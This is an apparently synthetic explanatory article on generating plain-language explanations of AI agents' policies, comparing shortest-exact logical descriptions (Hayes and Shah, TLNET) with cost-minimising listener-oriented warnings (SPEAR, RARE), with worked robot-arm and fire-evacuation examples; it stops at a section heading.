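# Explaining an AI Agent's Policy in Plain-Language Predicates: Explanation Cost, Verbosity and Usefulness

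## Describing a policy in words: predicates, costs and usefulness

A policy is the rule by which an automated agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, chooses an action in each situation. A policy explanation puts part of that rule into words by naming the situations in which the agent takes a certain action. Someone working beside a robot might ask "when do you pick up a part?" and get the answer "when the part is within reach". Researchers in robotics and in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by trial and error, have written programs that compose such answers. A completely accurate answer can run to dozens of clauses, but a short one usually gets some situations wrong.

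### States, actions and rewards

*Explainability in reinforcement learning* (Krajna, Brcic and colleagues, 2022) sets out the vocabulary that most of the field shares. An agent is in a state, its situation at one moment. When it takes an action, the state changes and the agent receives a number called the reward, which is determined by the reward function. The agent aims to maximize its total reward over time, so an action with a poor immediate reward can still be the right one if it leads to larger rewards later. The policy, usually written π, assigns an action to every state.

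Take a robot arm beside a conveyor belt. A part sits at one of five positions on the belt, the arm can reach positions 3 and 4, and the gripper is either empty or full, which makes ten states. The arm can pick up, place what it holds in a box, or wait. Suppose the reward function gives +10 for each part in the box, −1 for each step that passes and −50 for knocking a part off the belt. Swinging a full gripper while another part lies in front of the arm risks a collision, so a sensible policy would be this one:

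| Part within reach? | Gripper full? | Action | Number of states |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | pick up | 2 |
| no | yes | place in box | 3 |
| yes | yes | wait | 2 |
| no | no | wait | 3 |

Anyone can read this policy off the table. This is rarely possible with learned policies, because the state is typically a list of continuous measurements and the rule is stored in the weights of a neural network. Some techniques can show which measurements influenced a single action, but Baier, Keane and colleagues point out in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* that this does not explain how the action serves the agent's long-term objective. Their overview, from the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, still lists how to communicate a complex policy among the field's open questions.

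### From tests to sentences

Verbal descriptions are built from predicates. A predicate is a yes-or-no test on the state, paired with a phrase describing what it tests. *Single-shot policy explanation to improve task performance via semantic reward coaching* (Tabrez, Leonard and Hayes, 2025) gives the example of a test for whether someone is in the central hallway of a building, with the phrase "X is in the central hallway". The program computes with the test but the listener hears the phrase, so the description works only if the listener draws the edges of the hallway roughly where the program does. Tabrez and colleagues state this as an assumption, and concede that someone may have to write the predicates by hand for each new setting.

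Two predicates are enough for the arm. Let R stand for "the part is within reach" and F for "the gripper is full". Joining predicates with "and" makes a composite predicate, which is true only when all its members are true. "Not" reverses a test. "Or" joins whole groups. With these three words, the answer to "when do you wait?" is

(R and F) or (not R and not F)

or in English, "I wait when the part is within reach and the gripper is full, or when the part is out of reach and the gripper is empty." Logicians call this shape disjunctive normal form: only "and" and "not" appear inside a group, and "or" stands between the groups. Each group is a clause. The five waiting states are the state region that the sentence has to describe. Any region that the predicates can mark off at all has a description in this form, since one can always go through the combinations of yes and no that occur in it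 and write a clause for each.

Such a list is often longer than it needs to be. The answer to "When do you not pick up?" covers three rows of the table, so it has three clauses with two conditions each, but it can be shortened to "when the part is out of reach or the gripper is full". The waiting rule can't be shortened, because removing any condition would make it false.

Working systems produce the same kind of sentence from numerical data. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that tilt mobile-phone antennas. Predicates sort measurements such as interference and signal power into levels like "low", "medium" and "high", and a fixed template turns the result into text. A sample answer tells a user when an agent will tilt its antenna upwards. Each clause of the answer joins five conditions, and the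 paper prints only two of the clauses to save space.

### Why descriptions grow long

A program can combine n base predicates (single tests like R and F) into up to $2^n - 1$ composite predicates, counting a single test as a group of one, as Tabrez and colleagues do. Each base predicate is either in the group or out of it, which gives $2^n$ groups, and the empty one is excluded. Two predicates give 3 candidates, ten give 1,023 and twenty give more than a million. If "not" is also allowed, each predicate can appear as is, appear negated or be left out, and the count rises to $3^n - 1$.

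These figures measure how many options a program has to choose among. The length of the chosen sentence depends on which combinations of predicate values the region covers. The arm's waiting rule is a small example of the worst case, because the arm waits when an even number of its predicates are true. A rule of that pattern over ten predicates needs 512 clauses of ten conditions each, and no equivalent rule in disjunctive normal form is shorter.

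Trained agents usually visit far fewer situations than their predicates could describe. *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2022) describes three rescue robots with six yes-or-no predicates each. These 18 predicates allow 262,144 combinations, but the trained team reached only 63 of them. That is few for a computer to process but still a lot for a person to listen to, and a team of five robots reached 839.

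A description can also get longer because the available predicates don't match the behaviour. Suppose the arm learns that a part at position 4 slides away before the gripper closes, and so picks up only at position 3. No combination of R and F now describes exactly when the arm picks up. "Within reach and gripper empty" is an overstatement because it includes a state in which the arm does not pick up. (An understatement leaves out a state that belongs.) A designer can accept the error and give a relaxed description, or add a predicate such as "the part has only just come within reach", which keeps the description exact but makes it longer.

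This is the usual situation with learned policies. Terra and colleagues note that the same condition can lead to different actions once numbers are turned into labels. In their example, an expert would call a signal-to-noise ratio "high" above 13 decibels, but many of the agent's data points, from several different actions, cluster around that value and separate better at 10. Moving the threshold to 10 makes the label describe the agent's behavior better, but it no longer matches what the expert means by "high".

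They tested an earlier method, from Bradley Hayes and Julie Shah's *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (2017), on a simulated lunar lander, with each measurement labeled either "low" or "high". It produced 56.9 clauses on average. On two simpler tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and driving a weak car up a hill, it produced nothing. Every combination of labels had appeared among the states in which the agent took a given action, and a condition that always holds can't help a listener predict when the agent will take that action.

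Finer labels make explanations more accurate but longer. In Terra and colleagues' method, going from two levels per measurement to six lengthened the average explanation from 14.8 to 21.3 clauses across four test environments. It also raised the F1 score, which measures how well rules taken from the explanation reproduce the agent's choices, from 59.1 to 75.1 out of 100. Adding a seventh level did not raise the F1 score further.

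### Accurate descriptions and usable ones

Each added phrase takes some of the listener's time and attention. To account for this, a program can assign a number, called an explanation cost, to each predicate or to the whole explanation, and favor explanations with a low cost. Tabrez and colleagues suggest basing the cost on the length of the phrase or the time it takes to say. The aim is to avoid verbosity, meaning length beyond what the listener needs.

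Word count alone doesn't show how much information a listener needs, or what kind. *One-shot Policy Elicitation via Semantic Reward Manipulation* (Tabrez, Leonard and Hayes, 2021) introduced the example of a visitor who has come to a building for a meeting and has to escape a fire. A system that knows where the fire is could say "There's a fire near Conference Room 3" or "The north half of the building is on fire". The first is more accurate, but a visitor who doesn't know where that room is may not know how to change route. The visitor can act on the second, even though it overstates the extent of the fire.

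The reward function can explain the difference. Tabrez and colleagues' simulated evacuations give +100 for reaching an exit, −100 for fire and −1 for each step, and they treat the person as an agent whose reward function is missing the fires. Under this model, "the north half" adds penalties to the visitor's map of the building. It adds too many, but on the correct side, so the best route on the revised map leads south. "Near Conference Room 3" adds a penalty that the visitor cannot locate on the map.

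The sentence the visitor can use is longer, at nine words against seven, so minimizing a cost that counted only words would select the one they cannot use. For someone who has worked in the building for ten years, the shorter sentence is probably more useful, because the room number identifies exactly what to avoid and leaves any safe exits in the north half open.

How good a description is depends on the listener, an old point in the theory of explanation. Krajna and colleagues give the example of a man with lung problems who lives near a waste incinerator. Someone who knows his address needs to hear what the particles from burning do to the lungs, while someone who already knows that incinerators are dangerous only needs to hear where he lives.

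### Three meanings of "useful"

Researchers who test explanations on people often call an explanation "useful" without saying which of three results they mean: people prefer it to the alternatives, they can answer questions about the agent or its task after reading it (for instance, by predicting the agent's next move), or they choose the right action themselves. An explanation that achieves one of these results often doesn't achieve the others.

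Tabrez and colleagues found that people could follow directions to the right answer while learning little about why it was right. They gave 38 people recruited online five tasks, including crossing a grid, searching a burning building and clearing a table. Half received a step-by-step plan from the system, and half received a short description of which parts of the situation were bad. The plan group chose the right course in 4.74 tasks on average and the description group in 4.31. This difference was not statistically significant, though with 19 people per group the study could have missed a modest real difference. The description group knew much more about the situation, scoring 4.11 compared with 1.82 for the plan group.

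People's ratings of an explanation also don't always match how well they understand it. Boggess and colleagues showed 116 people a robot team's behaviour, once as a chart and once as an animation. Participants answered an average of 1.8 out of two questions correctly with the chart and 0.9 with the animation. Yet of the seven qualities they rated, including satisfaction and trust, only completeness differed significantly between the two formats.

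In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), 29 participants predicted an agent's next move much better from explanations based on a decision tree, a chart of successive yes-or-no tests, than from explanations based on samples of the agent's states and actions. Yet they showed no significant preference between the two. In interviews, some admitted that a sample-based explanation did not match what the agent was doing, but said they liked it at least as much as the tree-based one.

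A high rating is therefore poor evidence that anyone has understood the agent. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) also scores correct answers and ratings separately, which is safer. In Tabrez and colleagues' other study, 9 of 12 robotics and AI researchers chose relaxed descriptions as the kind they would want for further tasks, but this is evidence only of preference.

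Most methods for choosing the words follow one of four views of what makes a good description. Hayes and Shah look for the shortest description that is exactly true of the target states. SPEAR, the algorithm of Tabrez and colleagues, searches for the lowest-cost description that will change what the listener does, even if it involves some overstatement. Boggess and colleagues mainly try to limit what the listener has to take in, so their program discards agents and predicates irrelevant to the question before it composes an answer. Zhang and colleagues extract the tests behind a single action from a decision tree and let a language model choose the words.

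## The first view: give the shortest exact description

On the first view, a summary of a robot's policy should be accurate, succinct and legible, because people who work beside the robot plan around its answers. If an answer leaves out a case, someone may reach across the belt just as the arm moves. A correct answer of forty clauses is no better, because a worker can't keep it in mind. A program can aim for all three qualities by looking for the smallest logical expression that fits the target states exactly.

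This view is attractive partly because it needs no theory of the listener. Programmers who start from the same predicates and the same record of behaviour will get descriptions of the same length, whoever the explanation is for.

### Just enough to prove the choice

The standard goes back at least to *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Khan, Poupart and Black, 2009), which Hayes and Shah cite. A Markov decision process is a model of states, actions, rewards and the probability of each next state. When a program uses such a model to recommend an action, Khan and colleagues call an explanation sufficient if it proves that the action is best, and minimal if it does so in the fewest possible statements.

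They answer the question "why this action?", so their statements concern consequences rather than the conditions under which an agent acts. The value of a policy π from a starting state $s_0$ is a sum over states:

$$V^{\pi}(s_0) = \sum_{s} \lambda(s)\,\rho(s, \pi(s))$$

Here λ(s) is the number of times the agent can expect to visit state s, with later visits counting for less if the model discounts the future, and ρ is the reward it collects there. Each product of λ and ρ is a term. States with the same reward can share a term, so there can be few terms even with millions of states. The program sorts the terms by how much including each one raises the total, then includes them one at a time until the total exceeds the value of every other action. It counts each omitted term at the lowest possible reward, so the omitted terms cannot overturn the proof.

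Suppose the best action is worth 10, the sum of terms worth 6, 3 and 1, while the runner-up is worth 8 and the lowest possible reward is zero. The first term alone isn't enough to show that the action is best, since 6 is less than 8. The first two add up to 9, so the explanation can leave out the third. If the runner-up were worth only 5, one statement would be enough.

An explanation therefore gets longer when the decision is close. Khan and colleagues computed explanations for a system that advises students on courses, where up to four terms were available. One term was enough in 134 starting states, where the second-best action was worth 46% as much as the best on average. The other 48 states needed two terms, and the average there was 81%. For a system that prompts people with dementia while they wash their hands, no explanation in 382 starting states needed more than six of the 19 terms.

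Thirty-seven computer science students each judged three generated course explanations and two written by human advisors. In 59% of the 111 judgments of generated explanations, the student could understand the explanation without any other information. In 69%, the student wanted more information, mostly about personal interests, career plans and course difficulty, which the model left out. A proof that an action is best according to the model is not much use to a student who cares about factors the model omits.

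Most of the students (65%) found the advisors' explanations easier to understand. This is unsurprising given the templates, one of which tells the student that taking two named courses is likely to lead to six completed courses by the final term "about 0.86 times". Using fewer statements doesn't make each one easier to read. Khan and colleagues suggest that sufficiency matters to a designer looking for errors in the model, while minimality matters to a user. Either requirement can be relaxed to suit the audience.

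### From a log to a sentence

Hayes and Shah apply a similar standard to the conditions under which a robot acts. They note that even a co-worker who can read the robot's control code may not find the part relevant to their shared work, especially if statistical methods produced the code. Their program works in six steps, which the arm from the previous section can illustrate.

1. The programmer marks in the code which functions are actions and which variables make up the state. While the controller runs, the system logs each state and the action that followed.
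2. The system matches a question to a template, such as "When do you ...?", "What do you do when ...?" or "Why didn't you ...?". Take "When do you wait?"
3. It divides the logged states into targets, in which the arm waited, and non-targets, in which it did something else. The arm has five of each.
4. It evaluates every predicate in every state and writes the results as a row of ones and zeros. With R for "the part is within reach" and F for "the gripper is full", the five target states give only two different rows, 11 and 00. The non-targets give 10 and 01.
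5. It searches for the smallest expression that is true of all the target rows and false of all the non-target rows.
6. It replaces each predicate with its phrase and puts the result into a sentence.

The other templates use the same method. For "Why didn't you pick up?", the program compares the present state with the nearest states in which the robot does pick up, and names the predicates that differ. The method needs only logged behaviour, so it works whether the controller is a few lines of conditional code or a neural network. Boggess and colleagues later extended the templates to teams of robots.

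The search in step 5 uses the Quine-McCluskey algorithm, which Willard Quine and Edward McCluskey developed in the 1950s for simplifying logical expressions and the circuits built from them. It rests on one observation. If two rows differ in a single predicate and both belong to the target, that predicate makes no difference there and can go. Hayes and Shah illustrate this with the expression

(C1 and not C2) or (not C1 and not C2)

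The two clauses differ only in C1, so the expression reduces to "not C2". Their paper calls the form of such expressions "product-of-sums", but it is a sum of products, since engineers treat "and" as multiplication and "or" as addition. The error doesn't affect the method.

The algorithm repeats this merging until no two groups can be merged. For "when do you not pick up?", the arm's target rows are 00, 01 and 11. The first two merge into "not R" and the last two into "F", which gives the short answer from the previous section, "when the part is out of reach or the gripper is full". The rows for waiting, 00 and 11, differ in both predicates, so they can't merge and the two-clause answer stays as it is.

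A second stage is necessary because merging often leaves more groups than the answer needs. Imagine a robot that stops whenever its three obstacle sensors, A, B and C, disagree. Six of the eight possible rows belong to the target, and merging produces six groups of two conditions, each covering two rows. The algorithm now has to find a set cover, the smallest choice of groups that includes every target row. Three groups are enough:

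(A and not B) or (B and not C) or (C and not A)

Swapping the "not" within each group gives another exact answer of the same length that shares no clause with the first. The algorithm has no basis for choosing between them. A person would probably say "when my sensors disagree", but the program can produce this description only if someone has written a predicate for disagreement.

"Exact" also means exact only for the combinations that appear in the log. The standard algorithm may count any other combination as a target or a non-target, whichever makes the description shorter. If the arm had never held one part while another lay within reach, "I pick up when the part is within reach and the gripper is empty" could shrink to "I pick up when the part is within reach". The shorter description still fits the log perfectly, but it also implies that the arm would pick up a second part while holding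 the first, a situation it has never been in.

### Three controllers and an expert's wording

Hayes and Shah's three case studies are a delivery task, balancing a pole on a cart, and a robot that inspects parts. Together they cover hand-written conditional logic, reinforcement learning that stores its values in a table, and deep reinforcement learning, which stores them in a neural network. The range matters to their argument because a factory may use all three kinds of control side by side, and a co-worker shouldn't need a different way to ask questions about each.

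For pole balancing, the generated description is longer than the expert's, even though the program searched for the shortest one. The program must give an exact description using only the predicates it has, while an expert can introduce a new concept or leave out an awkward exception. For example, "I push towards the side the pole is falling to" covers both directions in one phrase. A program with separate predicates for left and right needs a clause for each, and more clauses for any states near the balance point where the controller acts differently.

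Comparing the generated answers with an expert's is a useful check on content, because a contradiction would point to a fault in the predicates or the log. It is weaker evidence that the answers are legible. Hayes and Shah also claim that their system helps non-experts diagnose faults, but similarity to an expert's text can't establish this, because the expert already understands the controller.

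### Equal prices and a cap

The method measures length crudely, counting every predicate the same however long its phrase is. "The gripper is full" has four words and "the part has only just come within reach" has eight, but both add the same amount to the size of an expression. The program would therefore choose two eight-word phrases over three four-word ones, although the listener would hear sixteen words instead of twelve. The method also ignores whether the listener knows what a phrase refers to.

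The second feature is a limit on the number of clauses. If the shortest expression exceeds it, the program withholds the expression and reports to the user that it can't describe the behaviour briefly. Each clause up to the limit adds a fixed amount to the explanation cost, and any clause beyond it makes the cost infinite. With a limit of five, the program gives no description of a region that needs six clauses, even if the first five would have covered almost every state.

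Refusing to answer is harsh, but it follows from the view. Five clauses out of six would leave out some states, and someone who relied on them would be wrong about those states without knowing it. A listener who gets a refusal at least learns that no simple rule in the available words fits the robot's behaviour. But refusals might be common. Any cap set with a human listener in mind would have blocked many of the answers that Terra and colleagues got for the lunar lander.

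### Time, and states that look alike

Quine-McCluskey becomes slow as the vocabulary grows. The number of possible groups roughly triples with each added predicate, so ten predicates allow 59,048 groups and twenty allow about 3.5 billion. A log with only a few distinct rows doesn't necessarily help, because the rows missing from it can also be merged. Finding the smallest cover is also hard, because the time needed by every known algorithm can grow very rapidly with the size of the problem. Tabrez and colleagues designed SPEAR partly to run faster than Quine-McCluskey.

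More computing power would raise that limit, but it wouldn't help if the vocabulary can't distinguish the states. For the arm that picks up only at position 3, positions 3 and 4 produce the same row, 10, when the gripper is empty, so that row is on both the target and the non-target list. No expression can be both true and false of the same row. Terra and colleagues got no answer on two of their tasks because of an extreme form of this conflict.

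Defenders of this view can reply that the predicates are at fault and that someone should write better ones. This seems reasonable for a robot with a fixed job, but less so for learned policies, whose boundaries may not match anything people have a phrase for. A new predicate may then be one that the program can compute but the listener can't picture, which keeps the explanation accurate but makes it harder to understand. Each added predicate also slows the minimisation.

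### Describing a whole run

A predicate such as "the gripper is full" describes one moment, but a robot's task often spans many. A delivery robot has to arrive at some point and avoid collisions the whole way. Temporal logic can express both requirements by adding operators for "eventually" and "always" to "and", "or" and "not". *Neuro-Symbolic Generation of Explanations for Robot Policies with Weighted Signal Temporal Logic* (Yuasa, Sreenivas and Tran, 2026) uses a version in which each predicate has a weight that marks its importance.

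They identify separate faults in bad descriptions. A description is verbose if it includes unnecessary predicates. It is inconsistent if repeated training on the same policy produces different descriptions. It is loose if it is true of the robot but gives the listener little information, as with "the robot eventually reaches the goal, or a hazard, or something else". Hayes and Shah's method directly reduces only verbosity, and the three-sensor example shows that two equally short descriptions can look nothing alike.

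The system, TLNET, is a neural network whose weights correspond to the weights in a formula. It learns by distinguishing 500 recorded runs of the robot's trained policy from 500 of a robot that moves at random. At every moment, the network receives a number for each predicate. The number is positive when the predicate holds and negative when it doesn't, and its size reflects the margin. The network combines these numbers into one for the whole formula, which training raises for the trained policy's runs and lowers for the random ones. The formula always has a task part ("eventually") and a constraint part ("always"), and the designers fix the importance of each at one half.

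Simplification happens in three places:

- **Filtering:** before training, TLNET removes predicates that behave alike in both sets of runs. For each predicate it computes the shares of runs in which the predicate holds always, sometimes and never, and drops the predicate if the two sets of shares are nearly identical.
- **Regularisation:** during training, a penalty discourages the network from using one predicate in both the task and the constraint, or in several "or" groups of the same part.
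- **Pruning:** after training, TLNET deletes the smallest remaining weight, retrains, and repeats this up to 34 times, depending on the task.

Yuasa and colleagues define a score from 0 to 1 for each fault. Conciseness is the average of $1/m$ over the two parts of the formula, where m is the number of predicates in a part, and a missing part scores zero. Consistency is the share of training runs that produced the most common version of a part, divided by the number of different versions. If seven runs out of ten agree and the other three share one alternative, the score is 0.7 / 2 = 0.35. Strictness rises with each "and" and falls with each "or", so adding a condition with "and" makes a formula stricter but less concise.

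They tested TLNET on five scenarios of a capture-the-flag game, a robot arm that pushes a block to a target, and a wheeled robot that has to reach a goal while another machine chases it. They compared it with NN-TLI, which deletes weights one by one if accuracy doesn't suffer; STONE, which keeps only the three or five largest weights; and a decision tree. The table covers the chase, which gives the clearest comparison. It shows each method's most frequent formula in words and its average scores over ten runs.

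| Method | Most frequent description | Conciseness | Consistency | Strictness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLNET | eventually at the goal, and always clear of the chaser | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.97 |
| NN-TLI | eventually at the goal | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| STONE (top three) | eventually at the goal | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| Decision tree | eventually at the goal, the chaser or a hazard | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.98 |

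The formulas differ little in accuracy, the share of runs each sorts correctly. The decision tree's formula is the most accurate and the least informative, because a robot that moves at random seldom gets near anything. Only TLNET's formula includes avoiding the chaser. In a capture-the-flag scenario against an opponent that hunts the player, NN-TLI's most frequent formula uses predicates 14 times and TLNET's uses them three times, again with similar accuracy (0.92 and 0.94).

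For the block-pushing task, TLNET gave the same formula in all ten runs, with one predicate in the task part and two in the constraint. The printed definition of conciseness gives this formula a score of 0.75, but the paper reports 0.42, the value one gets by adding 1 to each count of predicates. TLNET scores higher than STONE on that task under either calculation. But the decision tree was more consistent than TLNET in four of the five capture-the-flag scenarios. In one of these, it earned a perfect consistency score with a wrong formula, which has the player standing at the opponent's flag at all times.

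TLNET's block-pushing formula shows this too. It correctly gives the task as getting the block to the target, but omits a constraint that Yuasa and colleagues expected, that the gripper should not touch the obstacle. They suspect that the recorded runs contained too few such contacts for the network to learn from. A description trained this way covers how the robot differs from one that moves at random, so it leaves out any danger that a random robot also avoids by luck, even though that may be what someone standing near the robot most needs to know.

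Shortening the explanations did not reduce accuracy in the capture-the-flag scenario where Yuasa and colleagues removed the method's components one at a time. Without pruning, conciseness fell from 0.41 to 0.15 and accuracy from 0.95 to 0.78. Without the filter, accuracy stayed at 0.95 but consistency fell from 0.33 to 0.17. Across all the tasks, TLNET's accuracy ranged from 0.87 to 0.99, so its formulas are short and fit the behaviour, as Hayes and Shah intended, but are not exact, as they required. Yuasa and colleagues leave user studies to future work, and nobody yet knows whether formulas with higher conciseness scores are easier for people to understand.

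Some researchers who take this view see an advantage in measures that need no listener. Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, object that explainable reinforcement learning relies mostly on user studies, which serve one audience at a time and have no common metric. They learn logical rules from an agent's recorded runs, again using predicates supplied by a person, and compute scores for the rules. One score, the activation rate, measures how well the rules for each action match what the agent does. Another measures how much each feature contributes to the agent's decisions.

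They also measure separately how much two sets of rules differ in form and in meaning. TLNET's consistency score compares only form, so it would count the two descriptions of the disagreeing sensors as different, although they are true in the same states. An engineer checking whether a policy has changed during training needs to know whether the meanings agree. But a co-worker who hears one version on Monday and the other on Tuesday may well conclude that the robot has changed its rule.

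## The second view: give the cheapest description that changes what the listener does

On the second view, an explanation succeeds when the listener acts well afterwards. Any precision beyond what that requires takes time and attention without any benefit. An exact description covers every state in the target, including states the listener will never be in. But someone escaping a fire only needs a safe way out, so a sentence that gets them to take one succeeds even if it leaves out some fires and exaggerates others.

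Tabrez and colleagues' SPEAR turns this idea into an optimisation problem. The name stands for "Single-shot Policy Elicitation for Augmenting Rewards", and policy elicitation means getting someone to change their policy by telling them something. Unlike Hayes and Shah's program, which describes the situations in which a robot acts, SPEAR describes situations where the listener is wrong about the rewards. It can be used to tell a co-worker what to avoid, but not to answer "when do you pick up a part?"

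Tabrez and colleagues define success through the listener's reward function. Let $R_{init}(s)$ be the reward the listener expects in state s. The explanation adds a correction U(s):

$$R_{updated}(s) = R_{init}(s) + U(s)$$

For a fire warning, U might be −100 in every state the phrase covers and zero elsewhere. The listener then works out the best policy for the updated rewards. The explanation succeeds if this policy scores at least τ under the true rewards, where τ is a threshold that an expert sets for the task.

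The threshold allows some inaccuracy because it applies to the listener's results, not their beliefs. With +100 for an exit and −1 for each step, a safe route of 12 steps earns 88 and a roundabout one of 30 steps earns 70. If the threshold τ is 60, a visitor who wrongly believes a whole hallway is on fire and takes the longer route still counts as a success. Tabrez and colleagues suggest a lenient threshold for novices and a stricter one where mistakes are dangerous.

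The same paper states the goal a second time, in a form that can't be the intended one. This version requires a small difference between what the best policy earns under the true rewards and what the listener's policy earns under the listener's own beliefs. By that measure, a visitor who has been told nothing, knows of no fire, and expects to reach the nearest exit in ten steps would score 90, within two points of the best policy's 88.

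### One correction at a time

A program has to work out what someone believes about rewards before it can correct those beliefs. *Explanation-based Reward Coaching to Improve Human Performance via Reinforcement Learning* (Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes, 2019) proposed a framework for this called RARE. It assumes that people plan sensibly but may be missing part of the reward function, so a poor choice is evidence about which part they are missing.

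Suppose a grid has a reward of +10 in one top corner and +100 in the other. Someone who heads for the +10 probably doesn't know about the +100. RARE trains a separate policy for each combination of rewards the person might know about, then computes how probable the person's moves would be under each policy. The following formula turns these probabilities into an estimate of what the person knows:

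$$P(o_i \mid s) = \frac{e^{P(T \mid o_i)}}{\sum_j e^{P(T \mid o_j)}}$$

Here T is the sequence of moves the person has made, $o_i$ is one candidate for their reward function, and s is a state that includes what they know.

As printed, the formula responds weakly to evidence. A probability lies between 0 and 1, so its exponential lies between 1 and about 2.7, and no candidate can get more than about 2.7 times the weight of another. Suppose one candidate gives each of ten moves a probability of 0.8 and another gives each of them 0.2. The whole sequence is about a million times more probable under the first candidate, yet the formula gives them 53% and 47%. A robot could still grow more confident over repeated observations, but slowly.

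RARE uses its estimate to simulate what the person will do next. It then adds each missing reward in turn, simulates again, and picks the one that raises the total reward most. A template turns the result into a warning that taking a certain action in a certain state will make the task fail, along with the reason.

Reasons of this kind seem to change what people do. In a test of RARE, Tabrez and colleagues had people and a robot arm fill a six-by-six board with coloured blocks, under the rules that no colour may repeat in a row or touch itself. When someone chose a block that would make the board impossible to finish, the robot warned them before they placed it. Eight of the ten people who heard only the warning lost the game, compared with two of the ten who also heard which rule the move would break. The paper reports no significance test, but Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about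 0.02. Some of those who ignored the bare warning wrote afterwards that they hadn't trusted it without a reason.

RARE doesn't scale, however. With n rewards that a person may or may not know about, there are $2^n$ candidate reward functions, each with its own policy to train. RARE also handles only rewards the person doesn't know about, so it can't correct someone who imagines a reward or a danger that isn't there.

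Correcting one thing at a time can fail even in a small problem. If fires block the two shortest routes out of a building, a visitor who hears only about the fire on the shortest route will walk into the second fire, and a visitor who hears only about the second fire will still take the shortest route. No single correction improves the simulated result, so RARE makes none, even though a phrase covering both fires would solve the problem.

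In *Autonomous Policy Explanations for Effective Human-Machine Teaming*, Tabrez (2024) gives similar reasons for developing a successor to RARE, which he describes as slow, limited to correcting a single poor action, and lacking in context. By context he means what the listener can understand. The first-time visitor, for example, has never heard of Conference Room 3.

### Finding where the listener will fail

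SPEAR keeps the simulated listener but changes what the program does with it. In the evacuation tests, the program first observes a simulated person exploring the building before any fire starts, and gradually infers which exits that person knows. It doesn't have to infer which fires the person knows about, because it assumes the person learns about rewards only from its messages.

The program then follows the person's predicted route and keeps a running total of the true reward. Suppose the designer sets the limit for failure at −50 and the route enters a fire on the fifth step. The total falls to −4 over the first four steps and to −105 on the fifth, so the program adds that state to a list of states to describe. A safe but wasteful route of 30 steps never takes the total below −30, so it adds nothing to the list. This keeps the program from interrupting people who are merely slow, although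 the designer has to decide what counts as failure.

One simulated walk isn't enough when moves sometimes go wrong, because a person who stumbles sideways may enter a fire that the intended route avoids. Tabrez and colleagues simulated the walk ten times in their tests with unreliable movement.

The list therefore contains only the fires that the program predicts the person will meet. It leaves out a fire in a distant wing.

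### The integer program

SPEAR now has to choose phrases for the states on the list. It does this with an integer program, an optimisation problem whose variables have to be whole numbers. These variables can only be 0 or 1, since the program either says a phrase or doesn't:

$$\min \; \sum_j c_j x_j + L \sum_k \sum_j v_{kj} x_j$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad \sum_j u_{ij} x_j \ge 1 \quad \text{for every state } i \text{ on the list}$$

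The symbols have these meanings:

- $x_j$ is 1 if the explanation includes phrase j, and 0 if it doesn't.
- $c_j$ is the explanation cost of phrase j, for example its length in words. Every phrase has to cost something.
- $u_{ij}$ is 1 if phrase j is true of state i on the list. The constraint says that at least one chosen phrase must be true of each listed state, which makes the choice a set cover.
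- $v_{kj}$ is 1 if phrase j is true of the kth state on the route that the program wants the listener to take.
- L is a large penalty for each such overlap between a warning and the desired route.

The first sum is the cost of saying the chosen phrases. The second adds L each time a chosen phrase is true of a state on the route, so a phrase that covers three route states adds 3L. The chosen phrases must cover the listed states, whatever the cost, while avoiding route states is only a strong preference.

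Reordering the second sum makes the problem easier to read. If $n_j$ is the number of route states that phrase j covers, the objective is

$$\sum_j (c_j + L\,n_j)\, x_j$$

Each phrase thus adds a fixed amount to the total cost, equal to its own cost plus L for every route state it covers. The program searches for the set of phrases that covers the list at the lowest total cost. A designer could rule out overlap completely by deleting every phrase with a positive $n_j$ before starting, but SPEAR would then lose solutions that are nearly as good as the best.

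States that are neither on the list nor on the route don't appear in these formulas, so a warning can overstate the danger there without penalty. This is the main difference from Hayes and Shah's method, which has to exclude every non-target state in the log.

This view also changes the reason for using "and". A phrase in the program can be a composite predicate, such as "upstairs and near the copy room", and the finished sentence joins the chosen phrases with "or". Adding a condition makes a phrase longer and reduces what it covers. If the program penalizes longer phrases, the only reason to add a condition is to keep the phrase from covering the escape route.

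SPEAR builds its composites without "not", so its explanations can't describe a state in which every predicate is false unless someone writes a new predicate for it. To explain that the robot arm waits when the part is out of reach and the gripper is empty, a designer would have to add "out of reach" and "empty" as separate predicates.

The evacuation messages are all warnings, although the program can reverse the penalty and describe good rewards. A warning can be vaguer and still work, because it only has to name an area that contains the burning room but not the route. A message that sends someone to an exit has to identify that exit specifically.

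### Four phrases for two fires

Suppose an office on a slope has exits on both floors. A visitor on the ground floor usually leaves by going upstairs and along a central hallway, but the program's list includes two burning states upstairs, s1 and s2. The best safe route takes 12 steps and crosses a single upstairs landing to reach another exit. The program has four phrases. Cost is measured in words, and L is 100.

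| Phrase | What it covers | Words | Route states | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| near Conference Room 3 | s1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| beside the copy room | s2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| in the central hallway | s1, s2 and six safe states off the route | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| upstairs | s1, s2 and the landing on the route | 1 | 1 | 101 |

"Near Conference Room 3" and "beside the copy room" each cover only one fire. Using them together covers both, for a total of 8. "In the central hallway" covers both for 4, and "upstairs" covers both for 101. The six safe hallway states don't add to the hallway's total, and any other safe rooms upstairs wouldn't add to the 101. The program chooses the hallway, and the template produces "There's a bad reward in the central hallway", which a system for the public would presumably turn into "There's a fire in the central hallway".

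The visitor now believes eight states are burning, when only two are. The mistake does no harm, because the best route on the wrong map is also the best route on the true one. Naming both rooms would have given the visitor a more accurate picture, but it would have used twice as many words and the visitor would have taken the same route.

The penalty L keeps the program from choosing the single word "upstairs", which has a total of 1 + L. If L is below 3, that total is less than 4, so the program chooses "upstairs" and warns the visitor off the landing they need to cross.

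### When the only phrase blocks the way out

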